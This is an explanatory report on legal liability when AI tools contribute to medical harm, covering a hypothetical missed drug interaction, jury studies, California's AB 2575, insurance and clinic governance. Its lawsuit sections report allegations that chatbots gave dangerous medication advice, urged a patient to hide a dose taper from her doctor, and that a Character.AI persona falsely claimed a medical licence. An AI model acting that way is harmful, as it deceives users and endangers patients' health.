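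| Product liability, against the developer | The software's design or warnings were defective, and the defect caused the injury | Courts have not settled when software counts as a product |

The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. For every claim, the patient must also show that the failure more likely than not caused the injury. If an infection alone would have made him faint, for example, all his claims fail.

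### The doctor relied on a wrong answer

In the first version of the case, the doctor asks an AI service whether the two drugs are safe together, and it tells her they are. The man's best claim is against her. The antibiotic's labelling warns of the interaction, so an expert can easily testify that a competent doctor would have found it. Relying on the AI's answer probably doesn't excuse her mistake. That could change if competent doctors came to rely only on such services to check for interactions.

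The clinic is liable for a clinician's malpractice if she is its employee. It may also have been negligent itself if it supplied the AI service without testing it, but that claim is weak if she used a private account on her own phone.

The developer can defend itself with the learned intermediary doctrine from drug law, under which the maker of a prescription drug or device generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor. The developer can argue that its notice to verify every answer met that duty. If the software qualified for the FDA's exemption, the developer can also argue that the doctor was able to review the basis for the answer and should have done so.

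The man may never learn that AI was involved. If the doctor didn't record her question, his lawyer will see an ordinary prescribing error and sue only her and the clinic.

### The doctor approved a faulty draft

In the second version, the man's message mentions both the antibiotic and the dizziness. The AI drafts a reply saying the refill is on its way, and the doctor sends it. The case against her is stronger than in the first version, because the facts were on her screen, her name is on the reply, and the system's log may show that she had the draft open for 18 seconds.

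That log is also evidence against the clinic if it expected her to approve 200 drafts an hour. But he must prove that she would probably have caught the error at a slower pace. In Biro and colleagues' study, doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. If careful review catches only a third of such errors, she would probably have missed this one even with more time. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome. In states that don't, the clinic is protected because the human review it depended on is so unreliable.

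The same study could help him if he bases his claim on the clinic's choice of safeguard. If the clinic knew that doctors miss most faulty drafts, it was arguably careless to rely only on a doctor's approval. It could have had ordinary software check each message for drug names before the refill went out.

That check would also support his claim against the developer, because many states require an injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The developer will answer that it sold a tool to write drafts for doctors to correct, and that the doctor's failure to correct the draft caused the injury.

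### No clinician looked

In the third version, the AI renews the tablets by itself. The patient would find it hard to accuse a doctor of malpractice if the doctor's monthly audit sample didn't include his case. He might have a claim against the physician who approved the renewal rules, if a competent doctor would have included a question about new antibiotics.

His main claim is against the company. When one company built the software and also runs the service, as Doctronic does, it can't blame a separate clinic or vendor. But it is unclear what standard a court should apply. In a malpractice trial, the court would decide whether a competent doctor would have renewed this man's tablets. In a negligence or product claim, it would more likely decide whether the company designed and tested its system reasonably. The company might meet that standard if its software is right 99.9% of the time,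 even though it was wrong in his case.

The company may also blame the patient. If the software asked about new medicines and he forgot to mention the antibiotic, most states would reduce his damages according to his share of the fault, and a few would bar the claim. His claim is stronger if the software had access to his pharmacy records and never searched them for interacting drugs.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserves patients' right to sue, but its waiver of licensing rules might weaken a claim that the company broke a law meant to protect patients from unlicensed practice.

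### The doctor as crumple zone

In both supervised versions, the doctor is the easiest person to sue, though she neither built the software nor decided how many drafts to review. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this pattern in other automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even when that person had little control. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected.

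A doctor who has 18 seconds for each draft fits the description well. A national data bank that hospitals consult also records any malpractice payment made on her behalf, but there is no similar record for the developer.

The reply, which is close to the AMA's argument about accountability, is that patients need a person who must answer for harm. A named doctor can explain what happened, can lose her licence and usually carries insurance. She also has a reason to refuse a tool she considers dangerous. Without her, the man would have to sue a company that holds most of the evidence and may have far more money to spend on the case.

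This reply works only when the clinician has the time, information and authority to reject the output. The threat of a lawsuit can't help her catch an error in something she had no time to read. But excusing her would not by itself make anyone else pay. Courts can divide fault among several defendants, so the better remedy is to keep her answerable for what she could control and make it easier to prove the clinic's and the developer's share.

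### Blame for following, blame for overriding

A doctor who follows an AI's advice when it has missed a drug interaction should have checked for the interaction herself. If she wrongly dismisses a warning from the AI, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that warning as evidence against her.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the second danger is real. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues gave members of the public invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient when an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it and 56% when there was no AI. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist in that case.

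The evidence on following AI is more reassuring for doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar advantage.

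The participants read short summaries and didn't deliberate as a jury would, so the percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. Still, a doctor who takes these results seriously has a legal reason to act on every warning, including false ones. If she does, she will change a larger share of her correct decisions to wrong ones, and some of her patients will have unnecessary tests as a result.

### What AB 2575 would have changed

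California's Assembly Bill 2575, which Governor Newsom vetoed, addressed both sides of this bind. The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces, would have barred employers from punishing a worker "based solely on" her overriding an AI's output or relying on it. She would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow her employer's written policies, except any that forbade her to override the AI.

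The second part of the bill would have applied to lawsuits. A company that had developed, modified, selected or deployed the AI could not have argued that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that ends an earlier wrongdoer's liability. National Nurses United said this would stop developers and deployers from easily evading accountability.

The protection was narrower than it sounds, because the company could still have presented evidence that the doctor was partly at fault, that it had given clear warnings, or that something else caused the harm. In the case of the faulty draft, the developer could not have avoided paying altogether by arguing that the doctor should have caught the error, but it could have asked the jury to assign her, say, 80% of the fault. The provision also didn't apply to malpractice suits against licensed clinicians, so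 it would have done little for a doctor whom the patient sued alone.

The veto may matter less in these lawsuits than in workplace discipline. Courts generally treat someone's later negligence as a superseding cause only if it was hard to foresee, and a busy doctor can be expected to miss an error in a fluent draft sometimes. California law also bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026).

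An early version of the bill gave clinicians more protection, declaring it state policy that workers should not face penalties for relying in good faith on technology their employer had selected or approved. In April, members of a committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, worried that the bill might shield employees from any professional accountability and leave it all with the employer. An amendment of 23 April removed the good-faith clause.

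Hospitals and physicians' groups remained opposed. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), their coalition argued that workers could override an AI without review or supervision, and that a hospital would risk liability if it used peer review to correct a clinician's mistake. The final text partly addressed this by letting the labour commissioner consider whether the employer had another reason for its action, such as poor care. But a hospital would still have had to show that it was disciplining a nurse for poor care and not for overriding the AI, which is difficult when the poor care consisted of the override itself.

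According to Holland & Knight, Newsom praised the bill's aims in his veto message and urged the legislature to return to them. Because his stated objections concerned only the rule on retaliation, a narrower bill could drop that rule and keep the one on superseding causes.

### Developers who insure their software

A developer can also accept responsibility in advance. Since 2019 the AMA has held that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance against that liability. The company behind IDx-DR, the retinal screening software, has said it does so. Doctronic has said it holds a malpractice policy covering its AI.

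Such a policy makes it more likely that there will be money to pay the man if he wins. The insurer also has a reason to ask for error rates before it sets a price. But the insurer normally pays only once the company is liable or agrees to settle, so the man still has to prove his case or bring enough evidence to make a settlement worthwhile. The policy's value also depends on its limits and exclusions.

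A clinic's own insurance may not cover harm involving AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general business liability policies. The clinic may also have agreed, in its contract with the vendor, to cover the vendor's losses from lawsuits.

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would divide legal responsibility for harm differently. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI to serve a client, provided the developers publish specified information about the system. The doctor would remain responsible for her advice. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings.

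In the two versions of the missed interaction that involve a doctor, the RISE Act would make the developer harder to hold liable, which is close to what Elish warns about. It would give much less protection to a company whose AI renewed the tablets alone. The AI LEAD Act would settle whether software is a product, but the man would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused his fall.

### Pennsylvania and the chatbot psychiatrist

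A state can sue a chatbot company before anyone proves an injury. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, where users create and talk to chatbot characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) alleges that the company unlawfully practiced medicine.

According to the petition, a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", a character described there as a doctor of psychiatry. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April. The investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. It mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an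 invalid licence number.

Pennsylvania doesn't have to prove causation, because its medical practice law doesn't require proof that the conduct injured anyone. The state asks only for an order to stop the conduct, so patients would get no money from the case.

The state says the company broke the law by allowing a character called "Emilie" to present itself as a doctor. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* describes Emilie as user-created, so the company might argue in its defence that it didn't write the character's claim to be a doctor. No court had ruled on the allegations when the law firm wrote in May.

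Character Technologies had already faced private lawsuits. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over the design of its app after her son's suicide, treating the app as a product for that purpose. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others on undisclosed terms. Because the cases ended without a verdict, they don't show how a jury would decide whether a chatbot's design caused a death.

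### The suits against OpenAI over medication

Several people have sued OpenAI in California over advice from ChatGPT. Their allegations are unproven. No doctor stood between the AI and the patient in these cases, so OpenAI cannot blame a learned intermediary.

The case closest to a missed drug interaction is that of Sam Nelson, who died at 19 in May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI a year later. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax, a sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports the complaint's allegation that ChatGPT knew he was high and never told him the combination would likely kill him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose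 Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* lists claims including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Nelson had also drunk alcohol, which may make it harder to prove how much the advice contributed to his death.

David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT told him there were "no dangerous interactions" between Adderall, a stimulant, and the antihistamine hydroxyzine. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he also says that the chatbot supported his decision not to take a prescribed mood stabiliser, and that its encouragement led to his stay in a psychiatric hospital. His case shows how hard it can be to prove causation, because he had experienced depression and bipolar behaviour before. He also acknowledges in his complaint that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders.

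The most recent suit, filed on 27 October 2026, concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that her parents accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence. They allege that it gave her a plan for cutting her dose of the seizure drug lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to nothing in about 25 days, and told her not to mention this to a doctor. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (IBTimes UK) reports that she died in February and that the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy.

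To show that a safer alternative design existed, her parents point to OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less force. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the limit that would have saved her. This shows that a firm rule was possible, but they may also have to show that it was reasonable. A rule against all advice on prescription drugs would also stop ChatGPT from warning someone about taking amlodipine with clarithromycin. A rule only against giving plans for stopping a seizure drug would be easier to defend.

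A fourth suit closely resembles the case of the dizzy man. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, told ChatGPT about his dizziness and unstable blood pressure. He alleges it advised him to stay at home in a recliner, and he later had a near-fatal pulmonary embolism. Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* reports that, according to the complaint, his doctors concluded prolonged immobility probably caused the embolism. If they testify to that, he will have better evidence of causation than many plaintiffs, though he must still show that he stayed in the chair because of ChatGPT.

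OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. Its terms tell users that they rely on the output at their "sole risk", according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The terms may help OpenAI argue that it warned users, but a general notice is a weak defense when ChatGPT allegedly recommended a particular drug and dose, because users may reasonably give more weight to the specific advice.

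Nelson, Wan and Winters all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The withdrawal doesn't affect the claims for past harm, but Winters and Nelson's parents have also asked for ChatGPT Health to be suspended. Because that product runs on newer models, they would need to show that it still has the faults they allege.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that it had concealed safety risks, and eleven days later New York's attorney general led a group of states that subpoenaed the company's records, according to *OpenAI faces mounting lawsuits, state scrutiny over ChatGPT Health* in Becker's Hospital Review. The subpoenas cover health data and design choices meant to keep users engaged. Few injured patients could afford to obtain evidence of a design defect themselves, but these records could provide it if they become public.

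## What must a clinic have in place?

If the man who fainted sues his clinic for its own negligence, his lawyer will ask how it chose, tested, staffed and monitored the AI. Several organisations now advise on this. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The AMA's *8 steps to position your health system for AI success* introduces a toolkit for physician practices and health systems. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes.

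Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, note that the American guidance is voluntary: the Joint Commission has not made it a condition of the accreditation hospitals need to bill insurers. But courts may use it to judge whether a hospital took reasonable care, and a doctor could cite it to argue that checking the tool was the hospital's job.

### Before launch

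A clinic first needs a list of its AI tools that states what each may do and who is responsible for it. The list should stop doctors from pasting patients' details into public chatbots on their phones, and stop approved tools from being used in ways nobody has tested. For example, NHS England warns that a user's free-text instruction can lead note-taking software to suggest a diagnosis. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends two owners for each tool, one who knows the clinical work and one who knows the software, with a separate team to oversee them.

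A list of only prohibitions may backfire. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, argue that bans lead people to use the models secretly and without safeguards. A clinic that forbids public chatbots should therefore give its doctors an approved tool for the same questions.

Local testing catches tools that work elsewhere but not for the clinic's own patients. In the AMA's *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation*, a doctor describes an AI tool giving an assessment of a child that she knew was wrong. Nobody had tested the tool on children or restricted it to adults. Note-taking software may also work poorly for people with some accents or speech disorders.

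A clinic can run the AI on its own past cases before anyone acts on the results. A hundred cases can show that a tool doesn't suit the clinic, but they can't rule out rare dangers. The early phases of Utah's pilots have the same limit.

Contracts should stop vendors from using patients' words for their own purposes. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest terms that limit the data to specified uses, forbid the vendor to re-identify anyone, and let the clinic audit the vendor. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes a phase for ending use of a product, when the clinic must get its data back or have the vendor delete it. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) acknowledges that small clinics have little power to negotiate, but points them to sample contract terms from Mercy and Kaiser Permanente.

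Staff need training on the specific tool, including where it fails and whom to tell when it does. CHAI treats this as essential and general AI training as a bonus. Training can prevent misuse, but given the results of the Pakistani trial, a clinic shouldn't count on it to prevent automation bias.

### Telling patients

The Joint Commission and CHAI say clinics should notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent "where and when relevant". Palmieri and colleagues object that this wording doesn't answer the hard questions. Doctors don't ask permission for each device they use, and it isn't obvious that every radiology report needs a disclaimer about AI.

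British guidance on note-taking software is clearer. In April 2026, Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* reported that clinicians do not need explicit consent but must be open about using the software. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, they must tell the patient at the start of the session and write the notes without the software if the patient objects. Ahpra, which regulates health professionals in Australia, expects clinicians to get informed consent, particularly when AI records a consultation.

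How much a patient needs to know depends on what he can do with the information. If his doctor uses AI to look up a drug interaction, a general notice and an honest answer to any question will usually be enough. Recording is more intrusive, so he should be able to refuse it. In therapy, using AI without telling the patient can damage the treatment. If a patient is to answer questions from AI, he needs to know beforehand that it is software, when a person will read his answers, and what to do if his symptoms can't wait. He also needs the option of dealing with a person instead, without losing his place in the queue.

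### In daily use

Doctors need a written right to reject the AI's output without penalty. Otherwise, a doctor may accept a doubtful answer to avoid explaining herself or to keep pace with colleagues. The Joint Commission and CHAI's seven elements of responsible use don't include this right, and Governor Newsom vetoed the California bill that would have created one. A clinic can write its own rule that bars managers from counting overrides against a doctor but lets peer reviewers examine poor care. A one-line reason for each override would also help the clinic find faults in the tool.

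A clinic needs someone to respond to the AI's alerts, as well as a rule for when the AI sends them. Suppose the AI flags a man's dizziness as urgent at 7 p.m., but the alert goes to an inbox that nobody opens until morning. To prevent this, the clinic should name a clinician for every hour that patients can use the AI, set a time limit for her response, and name a second person in case she misses the alert. American guidance contains little about this. When Joyce and colleagues discuss escalation, they mean reporting serious safety events to senior leaders, which may come too late for the patient.

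Logs should record what the patient or doctor entered, what the AI produced, which version produced it and what the clinician changed. Without them, nobody can tell whether the AI or the doctor left a symptom out of a note. But keeping everything creates a privacy risk. NHS England allows clinics to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless the clinic needs them to monitor the tool. A reviewer then has nothing to compare the summary with. A clinic could keep the AI's draft and the signed version for every patient, and keep recordings from a random sample of patients for a few months. It should also analyse these records itself, since NHS England wants monitoring to be independent of the manufacturer.

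### When something goes wrong

Ordinary incident reports can miss the AI's part in an error. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they usually can't see the software behind a doctor's decision. Joyce and colleagues suggest adding an AI flag to the existing reporting system, so that someone who understands the tool reviews the case. A thumbs-down button would let staff report odd outputs that haven't harmed anyone. These near misses are more common than injuries and may reveal the same fault sooner.

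One clinic may see too few events to recognise a pattern. If a fault harms one patient in 10,000, a practice that runs 10,000 AI interviews a year will see about one case and may put it down to bad luck. A hundred such practices would together see about a hundred cases a year. The Joint Commission and CHAI therefore recommend confidential reports to an independent body that can share the lessons without naming the clinic. In England, clinics report concerns about medical devices to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme.

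A vendor can also change the model without changing anything on the screen. The contract should require notice of every update so that the clinic can rerun its saved test cases. An LLM may answer the same question differently each time, so the clinic should run each case several times before launch and again after each update. Otherwise, it may mistake ordinary variation for a new fault.

The clinic should decide when to switch the tool off before staff come to depend on it. Joyce and colleagues call for plans to pause or retire a tool, and CHAI tells health centres to set criteria, but neither gives a threshold. For an AI that interviews patients, a practice might pause after any missed emergency, or when at least three of the 40 summaries audited that month leave out something serious. If 2% of summaries normally have such omissions, the second rule would cause a false alarm in about 5%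 of months. If a bad update raised the rate to 10%, the rule would trigger a pause in about 78% of months. The clinician on duty should be able to switch the AI off without waiting for a committee.

### A group practice adds a second tool

Suppose a practice with ten doctors adopts an AI second-opinion tool that only the doctors can see. A year later, the practice considers an AI that interviews patients before their visits. This AI would ask questions and write a summary but give no diagnosis or advice, and a doctor would still see every patient.

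CHAI's risk tool gives both products its highest rating for closeness to the patient, because that rating covers software that informs a professional's judgement as well as software that deals with patients. The products differ in their separate rating for human review. A doctor reads every second opinion before acting on it, which counts as low risk, but nobody reviews the interviewer's questions before they reach the patient. If the practice looked only at the first rating, it might conclude that its existing safeguards were enough.

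| Component | For the second-opinion tool | What the interviewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Approved uses | Private advice to doctors | A list of suitable patients and complaints |
| Local testing | Past cases | Trial conversations, including with patients who type slowly |
| Telling patients | General notice | Notice before the first question, and a human alternative |
| Vendor terms | Limits on the use of data | Immediate notice of outages |
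| Training | Doctors | Nurses and reception staff |
| Right to override | Rejecting the answer | Stopping or repeating an interview |
| Escalation | The treating doctor | A named clinician on duty |
| Logs | Question, answer and decision | Full transcript, and when someone read it |
| Incident reporting | Reports from staff | A way for patients to report problems |
| Re-testing | Saved cases | Simulated emergencies |
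| Switching off | Return to other references | Staff interviews, and calls to patients whose answers nobody has read |

The vendor terms and the right to override also apply to AI that deals with patients directly, with small changes. The largest addition is escalation, because a doctor is always present when AI is used as the clinician's aid.

The second-opinion tool might need two hours of clinicians' time a week: one for a doctor to audit five logged questions at 12 minutes each, and one for incidents, updates and training. Suppose the interviewer handles 200 patients a week and is open only during the practice's 45 opening hours. The times in this estimate are assumptions, not measurements:

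| Task | Assumption | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse reads every summary the same day | 3 minutes each | 10 |
| A clinician calls patients with worrying answers | 5% of patients, 15 minutes each | 2.5 |
| A doctor checks summaries against transcripts | 5% of interviews, 12 minutes each | 2 |
| Incidents, updates and training | One hour | 1 |
| Total | | 15.5 |

The interviewer would therefore take nearly eight times as much clinician time as the first tool. It would have to save about 4.7 minutes per visit to make up for those hours, if a nurse's hour counts the same as a doctor's.

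The nurse's daily reading takes the most time, but she would still miss any symptom the AI left out of the summary. If she also read each 1,200-word transcript, at 240 words a minute, the total would rise to about 32 hours. If the AI drafted advice for a doctor to authorise, as g-AMIE does, reviewing 200 cases at 12 minutes each would take 40 hours by itself. If patients could use the interviewer at night and on weekends, someone would have to be on call for another 123 hours a week.

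The practice could start with 20 interviews a week and measure these times itself. Before hiring a nurse to read the summaries, it would learn whether they save the doctors any time.

### How many institutions do this, and does it help?

Many hospitals don't even test their AI tools locally. Palmieri and colleagues cite a study in which 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested it for bias. The study appeared in January 2025, so it is weak evidence about current LLM tools, and it didn't cover group practices. CHAI reports in its slides that 72% of health systems use or are piloting AI and that fewer than 30% have formal governance, but it gives no source. According to Joyce and colleagues, no organisational practices for keeping patients safe with clinical AI are widely used.

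In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that it certifies hospitals and health systems, not individual AI products. An independent group practice therefore seems not to qualify. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification. Its announcement describes oversight, monitoring and training but gives no figures on errors or harm.

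The guidance rests mainly on expert agreement. The Joint Commission and CHAI drew on meetings, a survey of accredited organisations and earlier frameworks. CHAI (2026) then developed more detailed playbooks with over 100 healthcare organisations, but its announcement cites no evidence that clinics using them harm fewer patients. Some components, such as ensuring that an urgent alert reaches someone, hardly need a trial. Evidence matters more for committees, dashboards and routine audits, which take time that clinicians could spend with patients.

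The guidance also conflicts on how much monitoring a clinic needs. The AMA advises monitoring every AI tool regardless of risk, while the Joint Commission and CHAI want more frequent checks on tools close to clinical decisions and only periodic checks on administrative tools. The second approach is more realistic for a small practice, which may have only a few hours a week for all its AI oversight.

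Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues doubt that many of them can carry out their own bias audits. They point out that hospitals rely on state licensing for much of the assessment of a doctor's competence, but no agency licenses AI in this way. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to test AI products. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics fear that CHAI, in which industry is heavily represented, could entrench the dominant vendors. England has a national register of note-taking products, but suppliers certify themselves and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their entries are complete. Independent laboratories could test a product's general accuracy once for everyone, but each clinic would still have to test it on its own patients and make sure that someone responds to the alerts.
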